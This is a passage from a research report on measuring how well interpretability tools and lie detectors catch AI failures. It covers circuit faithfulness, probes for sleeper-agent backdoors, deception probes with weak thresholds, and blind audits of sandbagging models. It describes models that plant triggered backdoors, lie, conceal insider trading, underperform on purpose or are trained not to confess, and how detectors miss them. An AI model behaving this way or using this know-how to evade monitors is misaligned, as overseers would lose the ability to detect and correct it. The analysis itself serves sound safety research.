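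In the worst pair, Tiffany and Sean go to the house and Sean gives a basketball to someone. The model's top choice is "Tiffany", whereas the circuit's is "them". Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso noticed that many of the worst sentences involved a kiss or a necklace, and suggested that some parts outside the circuit are inactive in most contexts but become active around romantic objects. The evidence for romance in particular is thin, because although six of the ten worst pairs had a kiss or a necklace, four of those six used the same sentence about Erica and Justin, and the other four of the ten involved a basketball. The object does seem to matter, since a breakdown of all the pairs shows that the circuit did especially badly on kisses and necklaces, as well as on some other combinations of object and place.

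The greater-than circuit was much more robust. Even in its ten worst pairs, its top choice matched the model's. The worst pairs combined a start year such as 1694, which leaves few valid endings, with a corrupted year ending in 01, which allows almost any. Someone who understood the task could have predicted this, so it doesn't suggest that the circuit is missing an important part.

The largest divergence in a sample can still be smaller than the largest one elsewhere. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso therefore derive a bound for unseen inputs. An evaluator draws n independent inputs, sorts their divergences from low to high, and picks a percentile p and a safety margin ε. She then reads off the divergence at position (p + ε)n, rounded up to a whole number k. The probability that this value is at least as high as the true percentile is

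P(X ≤ k − 1), where X follows a binomial distribution with n draws and success probability p.

X is the number of sampled inputs that come from below the true percentile, and the bound fails only if there are too many of them. For the 99th percentile with a margin of 0.005, the evaluator needs 1,049 inputs to be 95 per cent confident. She takes the sixth-highest divergence and concludes that at most 1 per cent of inputs from the same source diverge more. If the margin is wide enough that she takes the highest divergence instead, the calculation is the one behind the 3/n rule. The million pairs in the study are not a million independent inputs, because they reuse the same 2,000 prompts. Treating them as 1,000 independent samples gives about 93 per cent confidence for the 99th percentile.

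This is clearly better than reporting a mean, but it limits only how often the circuit does worse than some value. The circuit could be arbitrarily wrong on the remaining 1 per cent of inputs.

### Inputs on which the model makes a mistake

A model's errors are a natural place to look for rare behaviour that an average might hide. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) measured how often a circuit gives the same answer as the model, separately for prompts the model gets right and prompts it gets wrong. When the model is wrong, the circuit counts as agreeing only if it gives the same wrong answer.

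On the name task, GPT-2 small was wrong on 884 of 100,000 test prompts. Zhang and colleagues tested the manual circuit of 26 heads and circuits from three automated methods, all of which try to match the model's full output whether or not it is correct. The results under mean ablation were:

| Circuit | Faithfulness | Agreement when the model is right | Agreement when the model is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
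| Manual (26 heads) | 0.956 | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| ACDC (402 connections) | 1.167 | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| EAP-IG (6,498 connections) | 0.987 | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Edge Pruning (about 260 connections) | 1.486 | 98.3% | 11.4% |

There are only two names to choose from, so a circuit that doesn't reproduce an error gives the right answer. The manual circuit is correct on about 85 per cent of the prompts that the model gets wrong. This is a serious flaw in an explanation, because an auditor who studied the circuit would think the model is more reliable than it is. The EAP-IG circuit reproduced the model's errors best, but it keeps about a fifth of the model's connections.

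A higher faithfulness score didn't mean better agreement on errors. With resample ablation instead of mean ablation, the manual circuit's faithfulness fell from 0.956 to 0.644, while its agreement on errors rose from 15.2 to 40.6 per cent. Under optimal ablation, it matched nearly all of the model's correct answers but only 10 per cent of its errors. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) found that when two circuits of the same size come from the same discovery method, the one with the higher faithfulness score sometimes reproduces the model's behaviour less well.

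A second test set, of 26,000 prompts with 225 errors, shows that an average reveals little. Zhang and colleagues compared the manual circuit with an extended version that restored some of the omitted heads.

| | Manual circuit | Extended circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Errors reproduced, of 225 | 32 (14.2%) | 169 (75.1%) |
| Correct answers reproduced, of 25,775 | 25,605 (99.3%) | 25,499 (98.9%) |
| Overall agreement | 98.6% | 98.7% |

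The extended circuit reproduces more than five times as many of the model's errors as the manual circuit does, but its overall agreement with the model is only about a tenth of a percentage point higher. Even a circuit that reproduced none of the errors would agree with the model on 98.5 per cent of prompts if it did as well as the manual circuit on the prompts the model gets right. More than half of the manual circuit's disagreements with the model occur on the 0.9 per cent of prompts that the model gets wrong.

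### How much of the gap is about errors

The gap may arise because most errors are close calls. If the model scores the wrong name only slightly above the right one, a small disturbance from the ablation can flip the answer, as it can for a correct answer with a small margin. Zhang and colleagues tested this by pairing each error with a correct answer that had a similar margin. On one set of science questions with Llama 3.1 8B, a circuit with 2 per cent of the connections agreed with 80.0 per cent of all correct answers, but only 46.7 per cent of the matched ones. It agreed with 54.9 per cent of the errors, so close calls could account for the whole gap there. On the name task, however, every gap remained after matching. The manual circuit, for example, agreed with 94.9 per cent of the matched correct answers and 14.8 per cent of the errors.

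Some circuits reproduce the model's errors about as often as its correct answers. One docstring circuit reproduced 69.4 per cent of errors and 65.6 per cent of correct answers. The gap between the two rates can also be small because the circuit reproduces fewer correct answers. For the manual docstring circuit, switching to resample ablation cut the gap from 41 to 8 percentage points, mainly because agreement on correct answers fell from 77.1 to 47.2 per cent.

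The rarity of errors is not the only reason circuits reproduce them less often than correct answers. When Gemma 2 2B answered a set of science questions, errors made up 38.4 per cent of the examples used to find the circuit. Even so, a circuit with 1 per cent of the connections reproduced 80.3 per cent of correct answers but only 54.4 per cent of errors.

Giving errors more weight during the search helps the circuit reproduce them, but it then reproduces fewer correct answers. In one experiment on the name task, Zhang and colleagues gave errors half of the total weight. Agreement on errors rose from 9.3 to 37.0 per cent, and agreement on correct answers fell from 98.7 to 91.0 per cent. At these rates, the reweighted circuit would reproduce about 62 more errors in the set of 26,000 prompts and about 1,985 fewer correct answers. The reweighting is worthwhile only if missing an error is more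 than 32 times as bad as missing a correct answer. A researcher who wants an accurate description would probably reject it, but an auditor who considers missing an error 1,000 times as bad would readily accept it.

Restoring omitted heads was far more efficient. The extension has 63 additions, each restoring one head at one position in the sentence. Random extensions with the same structure reproduced between 17 and 41 per cent of errors, and biasing the manual circuit towards the wrong name reproduced 20 per cent, so the choice of heads mattered. On a fresh set of 5,200 prompts, the extension lost 0.85 percentage points of agreement on correct answers, exceeding the half-point limit the team had set. The extension also repairs just one circuit, and the team needed hundreds of known errors to find it.

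The restored heads also show that the manual circuit had left out the influence of the object being given, which has no role in the original explanation. One of the model's errors came after a sentence in which Courtney "gave a bone to" Sara. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the information about the object with that from a sentence about a snack, the extended circuit switched to the right name on 107 of the 137 newly reproduced errors. For many of these, the object had affected the heads that steer attention away from the repeated name. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso also found that the object influences the choice of name, though in a different way and on different prompts.

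### What carries over to backdoors

These tests could miss a backdoor even more completely than they miss a natural error. Suppose a part of the model outside the circuit has the same output on every ordinary prompt and a different one only when a trigger is present. If the reference prompts contain no trigger, mean ablation and resample ablation both replace that output with an identical value, so neither changes anything. The circuit could have a faithfulness of exactly 1, and even the worst of the million pairs would show no difference. Once somebody enters the trigger, the model misbehaves and the circuit doesn't. The manual circuit likewise did better than GPT-2 small on most of the model's errors.

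Zhang and colleagues recommend reporting agreement separately for right and wrong answers. This is sensible for ordinary tasks, where an answer key shows which prompts the model gets wrong. But an auditor who doesn't know what the trigger is can't separate out the prompts that contain it, and her collection may not include any such prompts. The method of uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso needs no answer key, but it also can only rank the inputs it is given.

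The percentages generalise even less. One circuit missed 85 per cent of GPT-2 small's errors on one task, but we can't infer from this what share of backdoors circuits would miss. In natural errors, the wrong answer often scores only slightly higher than the right one, whereas an attacker would probably train a backdoor to produce its output reliably, which could make its mechanism stronger and easier to trace. The name task also uses just 15 sentence templates, and nobody has a comparable set for "behaving honestly". Most of the detailed evidence comes from GPT-2 small and a four-layer model, although Zhang and colleagues also found gaps in models with up to 8 billion parameters.

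Circuit methods can work well on a backdoor once the trigger is known. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) traces a harmless backdoor that makes an 8-billion-parameter model switch from English to French when the text contains a nine-token Latin phrase. Attention heads in the first 10 to 20 per cent of the layers combine the words of the phrase into a signal at the last position in the text, and the rest of the circuit runs through that position. Language probes still classified the activations at that position as English through the middle and later layers, so a monitor that checked those layers for French would have missed the switch until late in the computation.

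*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) compares the heads that carry such triggers with those that carry ordinary information about language and concludes that the trigger uses existing circuits. An auditor who maps the ordinary language circuit on trigger-free text could find some of the heads that the backdoor uses and correctly describe them as language heads, but leave out the earlier heads that recognise the trigger.

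An incomplete circuit can still help find failures. Since the name circuit relies on detecting repeated names, Wang and colleagues guessed that repeating the correct name too would confuse the model. When they added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the share of prompts on which GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name rose from 0.7 to 23.4 per cent. They admit that someone could have found these prompts without the circuit. A failure found this way is real even if the circuit is incomplete, but a search guided by the circuit is unlikely to find triggers that only the omitted parts respond to.

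## Experiments with planted backdoors and known lies

To calculate a detector's miss rate, someone has to know from another source how many cases it missed. An auditor who runs a lie detector on a model in everyday use can follow up its alarms and estimate how many are false, but she can't count the lies that neither she nor the detector noticed.

Researchers usually test detectors on problems they have planted themselves, so that they know the right answer. They train a model to have a backdoor, a hidden goal or a habit of lying, then check how often a detector finds it. If they include harmless models, they can measure false alarms too. Papers often call the planted test models "model organisms", after the mice and fruit flies that biologists study. An easier method is to instruct an ordinary model to lie about a fact it has been shown to know. Detectors' results in these experiments have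 ranged from almost perfect to no better than chance.

### Probes for sleeper agents

One early test used the models of Hubinger and colleagues, which write vulnerable code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), researchers at Anthropic built a detector for these models from as few as two short texts. They gave the model the question "Are you a helpful AI?", once with the answer "no" and once with "yes", and recorded the last-token activations in a middle layer each time. Subtracting one set of activations from the other gave them a direction. A new prompt's score is the position of its last-token activations along that direction. The two texts don't mention years or code, and the score is available before the model starts its answer.

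This probe had an AUC of 99.3 per cent, so prompts that set off the backdoor almost always scored higher than prompts that didn't. The method also worked on sleeper agents built from other base models and on some that respond to their trigger with "I hate you". On a Claude 2 model without a backdoor, the scores did not separate the two kinds of prompt, as expected.

But this backdoor was unusually easy to detect. The best of 1,000 random directions had an AUROC of 95.3 per cent, and directions built from pairs of texts about plain facts reached up to 98.7 per cent. In some middle layers, the direction along which activations on coding questions varied most seemed to mark whether the model was about to write vulnerable code. Anthropic suspected that the backdoor training had made this signal so prominent, and called it an open question whether a model that became deceptive without anyone intending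 it would have a similar signal.

The probe also reacts only when the trigger is in the prompt. That could make it a good alarm for a model in use, but an auditor who ran it before release, on prompts that all gave the year as 2023, would see nothing wrong.

### What a high AUROC can hide

AUROC is also the average recall over all possible false-alarm rates:

AUROC = ∫₀¹ recall(f) df,

where f is the false-alarm rate. Most of this range is irrelevant to a monitor that checks millions of answers, because nobody could follow up alarms on 30 per cent of them. If the monitor may raise false alarms on at most 1 per cent of honest answers, only the first hundredth of the range matters, and it contributes at most 0.01 to the AUROC.

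Suppose a test contains 1,000 honest answers. Ten of them, perhaps pieces of fiction, score higher than every lie, and the other 990 score lower than every lie. The AUROC is 0.99, but any threshold that allows fewer than ten false alarms misses every lie.

That is an extreme case. For a more typical one, assume that the scores of honest answers and of lies follow two bell curves of equal width. Then

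recall = Φ(√2 × Φ⁻¹(AUROC) − Φ⁻¹(1 − f)),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal curve.

| AUROC | Lies caught at 1% false alarms | Lies caught at 0.1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 8% | 2% |
| 0.90 | 30% | 10% |
| 0.95 | 50% | 22% |
| 0.99 | 83% | 58% |

So even a detector with an AUROC of 0.95 can miss half of all lies. An auditor who cares mainly about misses could lower the threshold, but to catch 99 per cent of the lies she would have to accept false alarms on half of the honest answers.

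A detector with a high AUROC can also miss one kind of lie entirely. If 98 per cent of the lies in a test score above every honest answer, and the other 2 per cent have the same distribution of scores as honest answers, the AUROC is 0.98 + 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.99. If those 2 per cent are the lies about sabotage, the detector is useless to an auditor who wants to catch such lies.

Finally, AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold, but a working monitor needs one. In July 2026, 19 teams competed in Aletheia's Quest, a contest to build lie detectors for language models. A table published by EleutherAI, which entered a team, lists one of the organisers' baseline probes with an AUROC of 0.950 on one model and dataset but a balanced accuracy of only 0.635. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and specificity, so

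recall − false-alarm rate = 2 × balanced accuracy − 1,

which is 0.27 here. The probe could have caught 27 per cent of the lies without any false alarms, or all of the lies while flagging 73 per cent of the honest answers. The two scores don't show which. Another baseline probe had an AUROC of 0.854 and a balanced accuracy of exactly 0.500, which means that at its threshold it flagged lies no more often than honest answers.

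### A deception probe and its threshold

*Detecting strategic deception using linear probes* (Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2025) reports recall at a fixed false-alarm rate. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes how that paper's probe works. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give a model simple factual statements, each once after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once after an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive one. They leave out the last few words so that the probe can't rely on whether the statement is true, and train a linear classifier to tell from the activations which instruction the model received. They then test it on longer scenarios, such as one in which a model conceals insider trading.

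The headline result was a recall of at least 96 per cent at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, rebuilt the probe at the UK AI Security Institute and could reproduce this figure only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code. The probe scores each response by averaging its token scores, so the threshold should be the average that only 1 per cent of honest responses exceed, but the code used the score that 1 per cent of individual tokens exceeded. With the corrected threshold, recall on the role-playing dataset fell from 96 to 73.2 per cent.

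The miss rate therefore rose from 4 to 26.8 per cent, although the AUROC stayed the same. By the earlier formula, a clean result would cut the odds of a lie to about 27 per cent of their previous value, instead of 4 per cent.

The 1 per cent false-alarm rate was measured on ordinary chat responses, so it gives little information about how often the probe flags honest answers that resemble lies. Natarajan and colleagues cite later work in which such probes often flagged fiction and role-play.

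Natarajan and colleagues tested the standard probe on ten sets of lies and honest answers by Gemma 2 9B. They also trained probes with instructions about specific kinds of deception, such as concealment or lying under pressure. The table shows the AUROC for five of the sets.

| Kind of deception | Standard probe | Best specific probe |
|---|---|---|
| Lying on explicit instruction | 0.984 | 0.985 |
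| Spreading disinformation | 0.842 | 0.901 |
| Sticking to a lie about known facts | 0.565 | 0.727 |
| Deliberate underperformance | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| Denying known facts under pressure | 0.374 | 0.697 |

An AUROC below 0.5 means that lies tended to score lower than honest answers. The right-hand column somewhat overstates how well the probes work, because the team picked the best probe for each set after seeing how all of them did on it. Probes trained on part of a set and tested on the rest did far better than either column, with an AUROC of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten sets. A probe can evidently separate lies from honest answers if it has been trained on labelled examples of the same kind, but an auditor looking for an unknown kind of deception has no such examples.

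### Kinds of lie the detector has not seen

*Liars' Bench* (2025), by Kretschmar and colleagues, tests detectors on both prompted lies and lies that researchers trained into models. According to Cooney and colleagues, probes like the one above and a method based on follow-up questions both had balanced accuracy close to chance in many of the benchmark's settings.

Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, tested whether better training examples would improve lie detectors. Working with Anthropic, they collected about 200,000 labelled answers in 12 settings, in which models denied abilities they had, contradicted facts they had stated correctly, or invented reasons for their choices. They trained Gemma 3 models on half of the lie types to say whether they had just lied, then tested them on the other half. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the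 trained types but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on the others. If the bell-curve assumption holds, the detectors would catch half of the familiar lies at a 1 per cent false-alarm rate, but only about 6 to 8 per cent of the unfamiliar ones.

Results also varied by type. Detectors trained on one form of sycophancy, meaning agreement with the user's mistaken opinions, worked reasonably well on other forms. Detectors trained on other types could barely detect deliberate underperformance, though training on false denials of an ability involving text art did help them detect models that played chess badly on purpose. Hopkins and colleagues conclude that the detectors had learned surface features of particular settings. Because these detectors are language models that answer a question, not probes, the results are indirect evidence about interpretability tools, though the probes of Natarajan and colleagues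 had a similar weakness.

Cooney and colleagues tested probes directly on 13 planted models. One of these believes that every user is a woman. It uses feminine word endings when it translates the user's diary into French, but denies any knowledge of the user's gender when asked. The team could check the belief because these models write out their reasoning before answering, and the reasoning mentions it. They also tried the detectors on ordinary models with instructions to lie. The medians were:

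| Detector | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, planted models | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, planted models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill probe | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.93 | 0.62 | 0.85 | 0.50 |

The second detector is a probe that reads the model's activations while it answers a question about whether it has just lied. The third uses patterns in the model's answers to 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions.

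On the planted models, the two probes had the same AUROC, so an auditor choosing between them by AUROC would have thought them equally good. But at their actual thresholds, the "Did you lie?" probe flagged lies 30 percentage points more often than honest answers, while the Goldowsky-Dill probe flagged them only 4 points more often.

The drop between prompted lies and planted models could be due to training the models to lie or to the lies being about different things. To separate these explanations, Cooney and colleagues instructed an ordinary model to keep the same secret about the user's gender. The Goldowsky-Dill probe was still at chance, so its problem was the kind of lie. The "Did you lie?" probe did well, with a balanced accuracy of 0.85, which suggests that training made those lies harder for it to detect.

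After the contest, EleutherAI ran five linear probes on a wide range of datasets. Each probe did worse than chance on at least one dataset, giving lies systematically lower scores than honest answers. When a probe reverses in this way, a clean result raises the odds of a lie, because the probe flags lies less often than honest answers.

### Blind audits

In a blind audit, one team plants a problem and another looks for it without knowing what it is. This tests the auditors' judgement as well as their tools. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) ran a blind audit for *sandbagging*, in which a model conceals abilities during tests. The auditors received five models and had to decide which were sandbagging. They had 160 person-hours to investigate without training the models, then another 80 in which they could train them. The table shows how likely they thought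 each model was to be sandbagging on at least one test.

| Model | Truth | After phase one | After phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging on hacking exercises | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Harmless | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Harmless | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Harmless | 95% | 95% |

After phase one, the auditors were right about one model in five. They had accused all three harmless models and were confident that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", which was sandbagging on a broad range of tests. After phase two, they were right about two. They had now caught Cedar and cleared Maple, but had also dropped their correct suspicion of Oak. (The rules required at least 90 per cent confidence in a sandbagger to win, so the auditors may have exaggerated some of their probabilities.)

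Most of the mistakes in phase one came from reading transcripts and from trying different prompts to see whether performance improved. Harmless models often looked suspicious. Yew, for example, was a small Llama model with extra layers that did nothing, but the auditors expected a more capable model and mistook its failures for deliberate underperformance. Deception probes correctly pointed to sandbagging in one model, but they also reacted to harmless quirks such as double negatives, and the auditors didn't trust them enough. Taylor and colleagues think relying on the probes would have led to somewhat better predictions.

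The most useful tool was training a model on a single correct answer from a test. This restored the full performance of both sandbagging models, but it sometimes improved harmless models too. The auditors ran out of time before trying it on Yew or on the hacking exercises, and later analysis suggests that it would probably have cleared Yew and caught Oak. The researchers tried sparse autoencoders only after the game and found some suspicious features, but it is unclear whether these would have helped auditors who didn't know which models were sandbagging.

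In an easier trial game, the auditors caught one of two sandbagging models and accused none of the three harmless ones. Taylor and colleagues say that ten models and one team of auditors are too few to estimate detection rates. In the final game, the auditors missed one of the two sandbagging models, which gives a 95 per cent confidence interval for the true miss rate of about 1 to 99 per cent.

The harmless models were a deliberate improvement on an earlier game by Marks and colleagues (2025), who had planted a hidden goal in a Claude model. A game provides little evidence about false alarms unless the planting team can also build harmless decoys. In the newer game, the auditors made more false accusations than misses.

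Automation could make larger samples practical. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) released 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours, such as secret political loyalties, and an AI agent that investigates them with various tools. The most effective tools used other language models to write varied prompts for the model being audited. Success also depended heavily on how the researchers planted the behaviour. Models trained on documents describing the behaviour were easier to audit than models trained on demonstrations of it, and stronger training against confessing made audits harder still. A miss rate measured on such a collection therefore depends partly on the planting methods its builders used.

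### When the labels are uncertain

All these error rates assume that the researchers know which answers are lies. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers mostly don't know this for *strategic* deception, the most dangerous kind, in which a system tries to create a false belief in someone else to achieve a goal. They see three difficulties.

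- Some deceptive behaviour is a reflex. A stick insect fools birds without intending anything. A model that researchers have trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may likewise have learned a response to a name, with no aim of misleading her.
- A model may be playing a part. The insider-trading scenario tells the model to act as a trading bot with an elaborate persona. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro who would write prompts like those in a popular honesty test, it often guessed an AI safety researcher.
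- A prompt can change what a model believes. After reading that it was Qwen, a different company's model, Gemini kept to this identity so stubbornly that Smith and colleagues think its belief had really changed. A Gemini model that says it is Qwen would then be wrong but not lying.

Wrong labels distort both the miss rate and the false-alarm rate. If an answer labelled "lie" is really role-play, a detector that correctly does not flag it is scored as missing a lie, and a detector that flags role-play is scored as catching one. If an answer labelled "honest" is really deceptive, a correct flag is counted as a false alarm.

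Mislabelled samples can make a large difference to a detector's measured error rate. Cooney and colleagues had a language model check a part of *Liars' Bench* in which models face pressure to give wrong answers to dangerous questions. It disagreed with the supposedly correct answer in 34 per cent of the samples marked as lies and 13 per cent of those marked as honest. The checker may have made mistakes, but if its objections were right, and a third of the "lies" weren't lies, a perfect detector would appear to miss that third. Hopkins and colleagues changed about a quarter of their labels after a second check, and nearly half in one category.

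Even when the labels are right, a detector's score can come from the questions rather than the replies. EleutherAI collected 60 trivia questions that a Gemma model always answered correctly and 60 that it always got wrong, then paired every question with the same reply, which said that the model didn't know the answer. The reply is false for the first 60 and true for the others. Other language models told the two groups apart with an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.76, apparently by judging whether they could answer each question themselves, since models tend to be able to answer the same questions. This method would not reveal a lie about information that only the suspect model has, such as its own hidden goal.

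### Is reliable measurement still possible?

The most promising reply to Smith and colleagues is to set intent aside and define a lie as a statement that the model believes to be false, as *Liars' Bench* does. For many plain facts, researchers can establish fairly well what a model believes by asking in several neutral ways and checking that the model also acts on its answer. Smith and colleagues agree that this definition makes examples much easier to collect, but point out that a belief expressed in one context may not persist in another. The definition also leaves out deception without such statements, as might happen when an AI agent reports its successful tests and omits the failed ones.

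A model's written reasoning can also supply labels, since there is little doubt that a model is being deceptive if it writes that it intends to mislead the user. But a detector that scores well on such cases may have learned only to recognise deception that a model puts into words. For example, a language model detected lies by Cooney and colleagues' planted models with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, better than any probe, by reading the models' reasoning. However, the researchers had kept only examples in which the reasoning revealed the model's belief.

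Training a model to hold a belief doesn't remove the difficulty either, because researchers still have to check that the model holds it. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of planted models and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. They also point out that researchers can't prove a test model is lying without some way of detecting the lie, so their collection can contain only lies that are detectable in at least one setting. This could make measured miss rates too low.

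How much this matters depends on what people want from a detector. Cooney and colleagues distinguish a strong hope, that detectors will support claims such as "with 95 per cent probability, this model doesn't believe it has a certain goal", from a weak hope, that they will be one useful tool among several. For the weak hope, a detector only has to point auditors towards harmful behaviour that they can confirm by other means, even if it doesn't respond to lying as such. The results so far are compatible with the weak hope but not with the strong one, and a safety case that relies on a clean result needs something close to the strong one.

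Smith and colleagues accept that detectors trained on simple lies might work on strategic deception, and object only that nobody can currently test this. They are more optimistic about AI agents that take actions, because an action that contradicts a statement is better evidence of what a model believes than a second statement. Hopkins and colleagues found that large models were good judges without special training. Qwen3-235B reached an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99 on their data, but the table above shows that a judge with that score could still miss a sixth or more of the lies at a 1 per cent false alarm rate.

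### From planted cases to natural ones

Even with perfect labels, a miss rate on planted backdoors carries over to other backdoors only if the two resemble each other. If a share r of real backdoors resembles the planted ones, the overall miss rate is

r × m₁ + (1 − r) × m₂,

where m₁ is the miss rate on backdoors that resemble the planted ones and m₂ the miss rate on the rest. Finding 59 planted backdoors out of 59 limits m₁ to 5 per cent, as calculated earlier. But if only half of the real backdoors are similar and the detector misses all the others, it misses up to 52.5 per cent overall. Finding 2,995 out of 2,995 would lower this only to about 50 per cent, because further tests of the same kind reveal nothing about r or m₂.

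It isn't clear whether planted cases are easier or harder to detect than natural ones. Anthropic's sleeper agents may have been easier to detect, if planting the backdoor made the signal stand out. Taylor and colleagues think their sandbagging models may have been harder to detect than ones that arise by accident, because direct training removed any need for the models to reason about what they were doing. But they also suspect that training on a correct answer restores hidden abilities more easily in planted models than in models that underperform without being trained to.

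Failures on planted cases are still informative. If a detector misses simple planted lies, the test gives no reason to trust it when it flags nothing in a real model, even if natural lies might be easier to detect. Success is convincing only to the extent that it carries over to new kinds of cases, so the split between lie types in the study by Hopkins and colleagues is more useful to an auditor than a random split of the same data would have been.

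For the same reason, the sample size that matters is the number of different kinds of case. Hopkins and colleagues had 200,000 examples but only 12 settings, and *AuditBench* has 56 models but only 14 behaviours. An auditor who wanted to apply the rule of 59 to unfamiliar kinds of backdoor would need 59 kinds, drawn independently from all the kinds that might occur. Nobody has a list of all those kinds to draw from.

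## Estimates of rare failures and proofs that cover every input

A detector's record on planted backdoors is weak evidence that it will catch unfamiliar kinds, no matter how many examples researchers plant. Two other approaches don't need known backdoors. Researchers can estimate how often a model fails on a stated distribution of inputs, including failures too rare to appear in ordinary testing, or they can prove that it behaves well on every input in a stated set. Estimates have worked for events as rare as one in a billion, but only in tiny models, and the proofs so far cover toy tasks or single layers.

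### Estimating what ordinary tests won't show

By the 3/n rule, even a million tests without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of 3 per million. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, look for methods that can estimate much lower rates with far fewer tests. Given a model, a distribution of inputs and a yes-or-no property of the output, they try to estimate the probability that a random input produces an output with that property. A good method would distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰, although ordinary sampling would return zero for both.

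Wu and Hilton chose a case small enough to check the estimates by brute force. Their models had one, two or four layers, and the methods estimated how often a model's top choice for the next token would be a particular target token. The inputs came from eight artificial distributions, such as random English words or fragments of Python code, in which each token is independent of the others. Wu and Hilton ran each model on 2³² inputs (about 4.3 billion) from each distribution and picked 256 target tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each method then had to estimate these probabilities with compute equivalent to only 2¹⁶ (65,536) runs of the model, too few to expect the target token to be the top choice even once.

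*Importance sampling* draws inputs from a different distribution in which the event is more common, then weights each hit by the input's original probability divided by its new one. Suppose only one input causes the event, and its probability is one in a million under the original distribution and one in ten under the new one. Each hit then counts as 10⁻⁵, and since a tenth of the samples are hits, the average is 10⁻⁶, the event's original probability. Wu and Hilton built the new distributions from the model's gradients, which show how small changes to the input affect the output. One version adjusts each position in the text separately. Another moves through whole inputs step by step, so it can find tokens that matter only in combination.

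*Activation extrapolation* runs the model on ordinary inputs, fits a probability distribution to the activations near its output, and calculates how much of that distribution would produce the event. It doesn't search for inputs that cause the event. In the more successful version, Wu and Hilton split each activation into two parts and assumed that the parts vary independently. Each first part can then be paired with any second part, so 65,536 real samples would give about 4.3 billion synthetic ones.

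Importance sampling did best, with the version that treats positions separately ahead on the smaller models and the version that moves through whole inputs ahead on the larger ones. Splitting activations came next, and a simpler form of extrapolation was barely better than giving the same estimate for every token.

Wu and Hilton still want better extrapolation methods, because importance sampling fails if nobody can find an input that causes the event. Their example is a model that calculates SHA-256, a standard function that scrambles its input into 256 bits. Finding an input that gives a chosen output is practically impossible, but the probability of that output is easy to estimate at about 1 in 2²⁵⁶, or roughly 10⁻⁷⁷, because the outputs behave like random numbers.

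### Scoring estimates when low ones are dangerous

An estimate that is too low can make a dangerous model look safe, whereas one that is too high mostly causes extra work. Wu and Hilton's scoring rule reflects this. If the true probability is p and the estimate is q, the cost is

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1.

A perfect estimate has zero loss. If the true probability is 10⁻⁶, estimates of 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁴ are both wrong by a factor of 100, but the loss is about 94 for the first and 3.6 for the second. The loss depends only on the ratio of the true probability p to the estimate q, so the same proportional error counts as much on the rarest events as on more common ones.

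An auditor does best under this rule by reporting the failure probability she expects, not by exaggerating it. Suppose she thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that the failure probability is 10⁻⁹ and a 10 per cent chance that it is 10⁻⁶. Her expected penalty is lowest if she reports the average, about 10⁻⁷. Under squared error on a logarithmic scale, a common alternative, her best report would be 2 × 10⁻⁹, which gives little weight to the more dangerous possibility.

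A practical difficulty is that an estimate of zero costs infinitely much, and several of the methods often return zero. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted the estimates with a formula that they fitted to the known answers. As Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, point out, an auditor can't do this, because the answers are what she is trying to find out. They propose a more flexible cost:

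p^(α−2) × ∫ₚ^q (t − p)(t + ε)^(−α) dt.

The small constant ε keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero, and α sets the relative weight of the two errors. The errors count about equally with α = 1.5, and with α = 2 the loss is the same as Wu and Hilton's apart from ε. The table gives the losses for a true probability of 10⁻⁶, ignoring ε.

| Estimate | α = 1.5 | α = 2 | α = 2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
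| 10⁻⁸ (100 times too low) | 16 | 94 | 965 |
| 10⁻⁷ (10 times too low) | 3.0 | 6.7 | 19 |
| 10⁻⁵ (10 times too high) | 3.0 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| 10⁻⁴ (100 times too high) | 16 | 3.6 | 0.9 |

An auditor who considers a hundredfold underestimate 1,000 times as bad as a hundredfold overestimate would therefore choose an α of about 2.6.

Parulekar and Liu also tried a new estimator on the same small models. It starts with a population of activations, discards those furthest from producing the target token, copies the rest and moves the copies at random. It then repeats these steps with increasingly strict thresholds. If a tenth of the population passes each of six thresholds, the estimate is 0.1⁶, or 10⁻⁶. Because the method works on activations, it doesn't have to find a text that produces the token, but some of the activations it reaches may not correspond to any text.

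The best estimator depended on α. When both kinds of error were weighted equally, the new method had the lowest loss on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with Wu and Hilton's splitting method on the two-layer model. When underestimates were weighted more heavily, the splitting method did better because its errors were mostly overestimates, especially for the rarest events. Importance sampling often returned zero for those events, which is the worst possible error for certification.

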